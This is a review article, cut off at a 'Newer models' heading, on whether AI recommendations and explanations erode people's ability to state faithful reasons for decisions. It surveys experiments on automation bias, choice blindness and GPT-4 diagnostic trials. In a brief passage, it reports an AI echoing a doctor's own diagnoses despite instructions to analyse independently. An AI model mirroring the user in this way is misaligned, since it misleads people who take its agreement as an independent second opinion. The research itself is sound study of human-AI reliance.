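# Whether AI advice weakens people's ability to give reasons for their decisions

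## What it means to state the grounds for a decision

Doctors, judges, recruiters and lenders increasingly make decisions with recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system may suggest a diagnosis, score a defendant's risk of reoffending, rank job applicants or advise against a loan. A person usually still makes the decision and has to explain it in a patient's notes, a ruling, a hiring record or a letter to the applicant. A person's stated reasons are the grounds they give for a decision, in speech or writing. Researchers have mostly studied whether AI advice makes decisions better or worse. Far fewer have studied how it affects people's ability to give reasons, so much of the evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes.

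Suppose a doctor in an emergency department sees a patient who is short of breath, with a sharp pain on breathing in, a fast pulse and a slight fever. He had a knee operation three weeks ago. An AI system processes his record and suggests pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The doctor thinks it over, agrees, and writes in the notes that the recent surgery, the fast pulse and the pain all suggest a clot.

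A colleague could ask three questions about that note. The first is whether the reasons are good. Do the findings support a clot, and has the doctor accounted for the fever, which might fit pneumonia better? The second is whether she could have given those reasons if the system had been down that morning. The third is whether the reasons led her to the diagnosis, or whether she accepted the system's suggestion and then looked for findings to support it.

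Whether a reason is sound is a separate question from who came up with it and whether it led to the decision. A doctor's note may be excellent even if all its reasoning came from the software. A doctor who writes that the system suggested a clot and is usually right has given a thin clinical reason, but quite possibly a true account of how she decided. A justification that a doctor composes after deciding may still be medically sound.

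### Three measures

The quality of people's reasons is the easiest aspect to score. Experienced readers mark the reasons against a rubric without knowing who had help. If people wrote their reasons while the AI's answer or explanation was available, the marks measure assisted reason-giving. To measure unaided reason-giving, researchers score the reasons people give in a comparable case with the AI switched off.

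Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this difference experimentally in *Borrowed or kept?*. They randomised 900 adults and analysed 659, who wrote short essays arguing a position on a policy question, such as banning private cars from city centres. One group had to submit a position and an outline before they could open the AI panel. Another was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and two raters who did not know which group each person was in scored the reasoning. On a seven-point scale, the group that had used the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on the second essay than the group that had no AI. The group that had outlined first did not score lower than the no-AI group. Writing a short essay differs from making a professional decision, and Liu and colleagues describe the result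 as an immediate decrement, without claiming a lasting loss. But they measured reasoning after people stopped using AI, which most studies do not.

Stated reasons are faithful when they match what actually led to the decision. Faithfulness is harder to judge because no rater can determine it from the written reasons alone. The note about the clot reads the same whether the surgery or the suggestion persuaded the doctor.

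Most research on AI advice measures none of the three because it examines only the decision. Its standard terms describe decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available evidence; researchers have reported it in clinical diagnosis, electronic prescribing and the reading of electrocardiograms. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Researchers can count all of these without asking anyone for a reason. A doctor who follows correct advice and copies down the supporting findings shows no overreliance, but she may still be unable to make the case for the diagnosis by herself.

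Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, observe that people in medicine and law have to justify their decisions to others, with or without software. Stating the grounds for a decision has several purposes, even when the decision is right. Reviewers can find mistakes in the grounds, patients or defendants can contest them, and colleagues and the decision-maker can learn from them. Giving reasons also shows respect for the person affected, a claim with its own moral and legal literature.

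These purposes depend on different measures. An appeal can proceed on reasons that played no part in the decision, as long as they are specific enough to challenge. Error correction is more demanding, because it needs the reasons that produced the decision. If the junior doctor simply accepted the suggestion, a senior doctor who shows her that the pulse and the surgery were weak evidence for a clot will not change that habit, and she will make her next diagnosis the same way.

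### Testing whether reasons are faithful

An experiment can get around the problem by holding the case fixed, varying the AI's advice at random, and checking whether people's stated reasons change to fit the advice without mentioning it.

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 doctors read the record of the breathless patient. Half, chosen at random, see an AI suggestion of a clot, and the other half see a suggestion of pneumonia. Each doctor makes a diagnosis and writes down the grounds. In the first group, 70 diagnose a clot, compared with 30 in the second. Since the patient was the same, the advice explains the difference of 40. If the doctors who diagnosed a clot cite the surgery, those who diagnosed pneumonia cite the fever, and hardly anyone mentions the AI, their stated reasons have changed with the advice but do not include it.

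Even a clean result of this kind applies only to the group. Around 30 of those 70 doctors would have diagnosed a clot anyway, and their notes may be entirely faithful, but the data don't show which doctors they are. Advice can also lead a doctor to a real reason. The suggestion of a clot might send her back to the record, where she notices an operation she had skimmed past, and the operation then convinces her. Her note omits the AI's suggestion but gives the real ground for her decision. An experimenter can narrow down the possible explanations by showing everyone all the findings plainly, or by varying separately whether the AI gives an argument with its answer.

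Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, came close to running the test. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In December 2022, ChatGPT had argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,851 US residents to read one of these answers, and analysed the 767 who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source. Participants' judgments followed the advice, which reversed the majority view in the version where the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. The judgments they imagined making alone differed between groups much as their real ones did, although these would have been similar if participants had been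 able to discount the advice.

That is good evidence that people fail to notice the influence. It is not quite evidence about the reasons people give, because the researchers asked directly about the advice and did not collect written grounds for the judgment.

In a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma and removed the argument from half of ChatGPT's answers. With the argument included, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. With only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, not a statistically significant difference. So the argument was not what persuaded participants, and one who later repeated it as her reason would have been justifying herself after the fact. The researchers think participants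 may have found the dilemma unpleasant, taken any advice as a relief, and rationalised it later.

The finding may not apply widely, because the test works only where advice changes decisions, and sometimes it doesn't. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI answers without reasoning changed moral judgments little, while answers with reasoning changed them about as much as a human majority did. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that advice changed many decisions among 1,925 people but had no effect on some, particularly those rooted in negative emotion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody, and the donations were the same in all three groups, even though people rated the chatbot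 the more convincing adviser.

Counting how often people mention the AI in their written reasons is simpler than comparing them with people who received different advice, but only the comparison can show that those reasons are wrong. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes such a count, from people who had just talked with a persuasive AI agent. Most cited personal or practical considerations, and fewer cited the agent. This suggests that some may have overlooked the agent's influence, but a person who attributes her donation to a habit of giving may be right.

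### How faithful reasons are without AI

People left influences on their decisions out of their stated reasons long before AI advice was one of those influences. A judge, for example, can leave sympathy for a party out of a ruling. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a psychology paper that reviews earlier experiments and reports a series of small new ones.

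In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought best. The pairs were identical. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer raised it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

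Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Participants who were stuck usually found it within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion, but fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said it had helped.

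Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by reporting a plausible theory of what would cause it, rather than by observing the cause through introspection. Their reports are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and seems like a plausible cause. Shelf position does not seem like one. An AI recommendation in the middle of the screen seems to meet both conditions, so on this theory a doctor should be fairly good at reporting its influence. It is therefore a little surprising that most of Krügel and colleagues' participants denied being influenced. Perhaps people find it more plausible that advice sways others than that it sways them, since only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same way without advice, while 80% thought so of themselves.

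The 1977 experiments are a slanted guide to everyday reason-giving. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They also reported that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Comparisons like the stocking study reveal error only across a group, because any one shopper might have had a real preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect it in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, on the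 spot, and no more than 26% by any way of counting. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method, which they named choice blindness, as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's programme.

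Researchers now dispute how blind the participants were to the swaps. Jarrett (2005), in *Why did I do that?*, reported Johansson's view that interviews had ruled out reluctance to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think reluctance explains a great deal. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out 84% from a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils had widened even at swaps they did not report. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. The task was easier than the original, with more swaps, a five-second look at each image and no sleight of hand, so it does not show that the 2005 participants knew about the swaps. Still, eight of the ten who never objected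 said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They gave reasons for a choice they knew they had not made, because the situation seemed to call for it.

The experimenter's authority also affects whether people object. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer crash partway through a similar task and had an actor fix it, either smoothly or with obvious bungling. On the next swap, 44% of those who had watched the bungled repair objected, compared with 11% of those who had watched the smooth one. By the final swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A trusted AI system could plausibly have the same effect as the competent experimenter, though the study did not involve AI.

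Other research suggests that people can sometimes report their reasons accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. The choosers also estimated the weights better than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just guessing from their own behaviour. Weighing nine features of a house is much more like weighing symptoms than choosing among identical stockings is. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of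 deciding. On that view, the shopper may correctly describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced her choice. This is of limited help to a hospital trying to correct errors, because it needs to know what influenced the decision.

Showing that AI has damaged reason-giving requires a comparison with people who decide similar cases without it, whose stated reasons will also be far from perfectly faithful to how they decided. Ideally, the comparison would include people who take human advice. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the same text came from a human moral adviser, and it moved their judgments about as much as when it was attributed to AI. Similarly, if a junior doctor defers to a consultant and then writes up the diagnosis as her own reasoning, her notes omit that she relied on the consultant.

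### Losing the ability, the motive or the opportunity

If the comparison does show that doctors with AI at hand write poorer notes than they used to, they may have lost the ability to write better ones. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling, and failing to acquire one because AI did the work during training is called never-skilling. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of trainees who do not practise making a differential, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, because they always receive the first one from an AI. Seniority is only partial protection. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out that expertise is uneven, and a doctor with decades of experience can meet a kind of case she never learned to reason about.

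But poorer notes have explanations other than lost ability. A doctor who could write a careful justification may have little motive to, because nobody reads the notes or the software fills in acceptable text. Or she may have no opportunity, because she has six minutes per patient and the AI's answer appears before she has finished taking the history. An observer can easily mistake either for inability. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment, the participants who stayed silent could have reported the swap, but they did not think the experimenter wanted them to.

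A doctor's notes may leave out her reasons because she is short of time or because she never learned to build a differential diagnosis. Retraining only helps with the second problem, where a longer appointment does little. To find out which problem she has, an assessor can switch the AI off, give her enough time, and make it clear that someone will read and question her answer. If her notes improve under those conditions, she still has the skill. She could lose it later if she never gets those conditions in her normal work, because she misses practice whenever she has no time to write out her reasons.

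## How AI answers and explanations change the reasons people form

A doctor who can still make a differential diagnosis may not make one if an AI diagnosis is already on the screen, which leaves her with fewer reasons than she could have found. If the system also explains its diagnosis, she may have plenty of reasons to write down, but the software produced them. Both problems can occur in one consultation, but they lead to different mistakes, and researchers have mostly studied them with different experiments.

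### When the answer comes first

Without AI, the doctor treating the breathless patient starts from his symptoms and considers what could cause them, such as a clot, pneumonia or a collapsed lung. She compares each possibility with the findings and perhaps orders a scan. By the time she diagnoses a clot, she has reasons for it and against the alternatives.

If the AI's suggestion of "pulmonary embolism" is already in the record when the doctor opens it, she may ask only whether a clot fits. The patient's operation, pulse and pain all fit, so she stops looking. Her note may read the same as it would have without the suggestion. The gap in her reasoning appears only when a colleague asks why she ruled out pneumonia, and she has no answer because she never considered it.

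In the main experiments, researchers infer this search from people's final answers rather than observing it directly. Those answers tend to match the AI's, whether it is right or wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three such experiments, in which 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

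In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant inside the survey. Hidden instructions randomly made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. These averages probably understate the effect of reading the advice, because participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. When they did open it, they adopted 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

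Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the puzzles came with wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. For people who had the time limit and used the assistant at least twice, accuracy depended largely on whether the assistant was right. They solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

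Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator. But the participants may have been behaving sensibly, since chatbots are often good at puzzles like these, nobody had told them about the hidden instructions, and the first two experiments gave no feedback on individual answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

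Their third experiment, with 450 people, weakened that defence. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the assistant, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, they answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.7% in the other group.

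Those are large improvements, but payment and feedback also helped people without the assistant. On the one puzzle each participant solved alone, accuracy was 64.2% with payment and feedback and 42.4% without. Wrong advice therefore still lowered accuracy by about 19 points among participants who got payment and feedback, if anything more than the 12-point drop among the others. Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

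In a summary for managers, Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments used seven puzzles with short numerical answers, which cannot support so broad a claim. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to produce shorter justifications, but they recorded only participants' answers, use of the assistant and confidence, not what participants could say in defence of their answers. The assistant also gave a short rationale with each answer, so some participants may have been convinced by its argument rather than stopping their own reasoning when they saw a number.

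AI advice seems to make people less willing to say when they have no grounds for an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI model they used got nearly all of them wrong.

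In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect did not depend on people choosing to ask. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 27.5% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

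It is not surprising that people with AI said "I don't know" less often. People who have just looked up an answer think they know it, and nobody had told the participants that this AI was nearly always wrong. The drop in correct answers is more worrying. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have accepted the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have worked out.

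In three of the experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, these paid participants asked it less often. In all three experiments, they were more accurate with AI than unpaid participants were. In the two experiments where participants saw the payment rule before every question, paid participants with AI withheld 7% or 8% of their answers, up from 1% or 2%. Paid participants without AI withheld far more, at 39% and 41%.

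Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer but not their ability to do so. The response to payment supports this for a single short session, but they did not test anyone after taking the AI away. They also don't know whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with an AI that was usually right, which is more common at work. Many participants probably had no grounds beyond the AI's word, but this is an inference, because the study collected only answers and confidence ratings and did not ask anyone to justify an answer.

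A doctor who realises that an AI suggestion cut her thinking short can write that in the note or start the case again, but people often don't realise that AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants considered purchases and matters of opinion with both AI summaries and user reviews available, then ranked the sources by importance. The AI summary influenced them more than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it above the reviews in under 16%. In about 28% of cases, they gave the reviews more credit when the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

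People had some insight into what influenced them. Those who ranked the summaries higher tended to have been influenced by them more, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.24, and the correlations for reviews were no stronger.

People may find it easier to notice an AI that argues with them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. Those participants also reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy, so these ratings gave little indication of how much it had influenced them.

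This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of when people report an influence accurately, since an argument may be more noticeable than a summary at the top of a page. Neither experiment collected written reasons, so it is unknown how often people would have mentioned the AI in them.

### When the AI also supplies the reasons

Suppose the system adds two sentences to its suggestion, saying that the patient had a knee operation three weeks ago and that people who move little after surgery are at higher risk of a clot. The doctor finds nothing wrong with this and agrees. When a colleague later asks why she diagnosed a clot, she remembers the two sentences, and by then they feel like her own view of the case.

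She may be better off than if she had seen only the diagnosis, because the reasons are sound and a junior doctor might learn from them. But she would probably have adopted a bad explanation in the same way, and if the diagnosis happened to be correct, nobody would have had much cause to examine the explanation.

Software can produce an explanation that reads well but poorly describes how the software reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between how plausible an explanation is to readers, how faithful it is to the model's underlying process, and how useful it is to readers. If a doctor repeats an unfaithful AI explanation as her own, the reasons she gives may describe neither how the software reached the diagnosis nor how she did.

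Bad explanations often come with bad answers, which makes the effect of the explanation alone hard to study. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by attaching wrong explanations to correct advice. In the study, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Some had no AI support, some saw only the AI's advice, and others saw the advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The researchers then tested how well participants classified buildings without the AI, and analysed their reasoning about the task.

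Although the advice was right, the incorrect explanations made people worse at the task once they worked alone and led them to infer flawed strategies for telling the styles apart. A hospital that checked its software only for wrong diagnoses would miss this kind of fault.

Participants given incorrect explanations also did worse while the AI was helping them. If they had only copied its answers, the explanations should not have mattered, so some of them must have read the explanations, thought about them, and rejected correct advice as a result. Spitzer and colleagues review earlier experiments with bird photographs and logic puzzles, which also found that mistaken explanations mislead people while the AI is present.

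Spitzer and colleagues measured people's own reasoning and their performance without the AI, both of which are missing from most of this research. However, people could attempt the task with no prior knowledge. An architect would probably have spotted a wrong explanation of a building's style, so the result applies most directly to people who are still learning. A trainee doctor who first meets most conditions alongside an AI explanation is in a similar position.

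Experience may not protect people when the question is a matter of judgement. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition and decided which should go through to the next round. The evaluators worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it. The rationales increased agreement further but did not improve the quality of the decisions compared with recommendations alone.

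The effect of the rationales depended on the type of criterion. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, separated objective criteria, which rest on measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. On objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference. The 72 evaluators classed as experts responded in the same way as the rest, but the classification was based on their links to the organisation that ran the competition, which is a loose test of expertise in health.

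Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version of the paper. According to that version, the rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject a proposal, including some proposals that an independent expert panel would have approved. The researchers also found fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

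The 2025 conference abstract reports that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening, but the version Wright quotes reports an improvement only from recommendations without rationales. In both versions, the rationales persuaded people without improving their decisions.

The researchers think that persuasive text replaced independent checking. That is plausible, but the main evidence is people's decisions and records of their mouse clicks. It remains unclear whether an evaluator who rejected a proposal would have given the AI's rationale as her own reason, or could have defended the rejection without it.

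Making the explanations more forceful doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people tables of facts about real individuals and asked them to predict either whether an adult earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, and participants learned after each choice whether they had been correct.

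In a study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations led people to follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so average accuracy changed little. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers recorded choices, confidence and response times but did not score participants' reasons. In medicine, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment with doctors and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

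The reasons an AI gives for its advice influence people much more in some experiments than in others. In Krügel and colleagues' bridge dilemma, adding reasons made no significant difference, perhaps because the recommendation alone had already shifted so many judgments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reasons made a large difference, even though they were only a sentence or two long and typically just named a principle, such as minimising harm. The researchers had chosen the AI's answers to contradict common moral norms.

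Giving people more reasons can also fail to change their decisions. Maier and colleagues found in their chat logs that the AI advisers had shared more facts than the human advisers and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ. An adviser's reasons can seem convincing to people who still follow their settled view of how much to give.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

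Explanations can also help people reject bad advice. In a 2023 paper, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. They had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, and found that overreliance changed with how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much people were paid. Spitzer and colleagues summarize this work as showing that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the advice easier to verify.

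For the breathless patient, the system might write that the presentation is highly characteristic of a clot. The doctor would have to work through the whole case to check that, which is the effort she hoped to save. The system could instead show her the surgeon's note with the date of the operation and point out that a clot would not easily explain all of the fever. She could confirm the date in seconds, and the point about the fever would give her a specific reason to consider pneumonia.

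This may explain why rationales mattered more for some of the evaluators' criteria than for others. An evaluator can check a claim about a measurable fact against the proposal, but she has no similar way to check a fluent paragraph on whether an idea is promising. In the earlier version of their study, Lane and colleagues also found that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the recommendation, especially if they had a rationale to examine. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, since people who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

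Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study had little they could check. The table gave a person's age, education and marital status, which make a high income more or less likely but can't confirm it. An explanation in that task can make a prediction sound better without giving anyone a way to catch a mistake.

People don't always check an answer just because checking is easy. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, instead of the stated $1.10. Such puzzles are often easy to check, yet Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers they received, even with payment and feedback. They would have needed some reason to doubt an answer before even a few seconds of arithmetic seemed worthwhile.

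People may also choose not to look at an explanation. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when they would have made their decisions more accurate.

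The research on checking measures whether people catch the AI's mistakes, not whether they can give reasons. The two abilities should often go together. A doctor who has looked up the date of the operation has confirmed a reason for her diagnosis herself, and she can give that reason without looking at the screen. But she could also become good at confirming the facts the system shows her and never learn which facts to look for.

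## Doctors' diagnostic reasoning with AI at hand

An exercise called structured reflection tests whether doctors know which facts to look for. They list the diagnoses they are considering and write down what in the case supports and opposes each one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, turned the exercise into a marking scheme for a trial of AI assistance, and a later trial reused the scheme. Both trials therefore mark doctors' reasons as well as their decisions, but for most of the doctors with AI, they measure only the ability to give reasons with its help.

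### Marking one answer

The doctor names three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis she thinks most likely, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Each plausible candidate earns one point. The findings for it earn up to two points, and the findings against it up to two more. The final diagnosis is worth two points and the next steps together are worth another two, for a total of 19, of which 12 are for findings.

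Suppose the doctor treating the breathless patient fills in this grid, and the record also notes that he has no cough and no swelling in his legs. Her marks might look like this:

| Candidate | Findings for | Findings against | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung (1) | Recent operation, fast pulse, pain on breathing in (2) | Fever; she misses the normal legs (1) | 4 of 5 |
| Pneumonia (1) | Fever, breathlessness (2) | No cough (2) | 5 of 5 |
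| Collapsed lung (1) | Sharp pain, breathlessness (2) | Left blank (0) | 3 of 5 |
| Final diagnosis: clot | | | 2 of 2 |
| Next steps: scan of the lung arteries, chest X-ray | | | 2 of 2 |

She scores 16 out of 19, or 84%. If she had settled on pneumonia, she would probably have lost only one point, because the rubric gives partial credit for a plausible final diagnosis. If she had accepted an AI suggestion of a clot and written about nothing else, she would have scored 8, or 42%, even though the diagnosis was right. Unlike an ordinary note, the grid has empty boxes where alternative diagnoses should be, but a chatbot can fill those in too.

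### Trials with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The graders who marked the answer grids did not know which group a physician was in.

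Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That gap is evidence against wholesale copying. Physicians who pasted GPT-4's answers into the grid should have scored much closer to 92%, unless they were getting worse answers than the researchers, who had refined their prompt in advance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs showing that some physicians entered the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summaries or ran short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

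A companion trial found a clearer benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung by chance might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. Expert panels wrote a rubric for each case. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case.

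The researchers warn that longer answers may explain the gain, because chatbots write at length and the rubrics gave credit for correct statements without deducting points for wrong ones. In the management trial, GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it, so the physicians could have either copied its answers or used them carefully. In the diagnostic trial, physicians who used GPT-4 scored lower than it did alone, which makes wholesale copying unlikely.

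*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working with the AI would help doctors. It used the same cases and 19-point rubric as the diagnostic trial, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, then showed the AI their answer and could revise it.

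The second group's answers scored 75% on average before revision and 82% after. The group that started with the AI's analysis scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than the second group's revised score. The AI alone scored 87%.

Everett and colleagues marked the doctors' initial answers, so their trial includes reasons written before the doctors saw any AI output. After the doctors consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth four points, rose by about 15% of the available marks. The published averages imply that scores for candidate diagnoses and findings, worth the remaining 15 points, rose by only about 5%. This rough calculation suggests that the AI improved the doctors' decisions more than the reasons they gave for them.

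The comparison between the two groups suggests the same thing. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but no better on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Some may have adopted the AI's conclusion while giving much the same evidence they would have given anyway.

The AI's diagnoses sometimes followed the doctor's, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had submitted her answer first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as a second opinion may partly be seeing her own opinion repeated. The 3% figure also suggests that doctors who saw the AI's list first rarely took all their diagnoses from it.

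### Newer models

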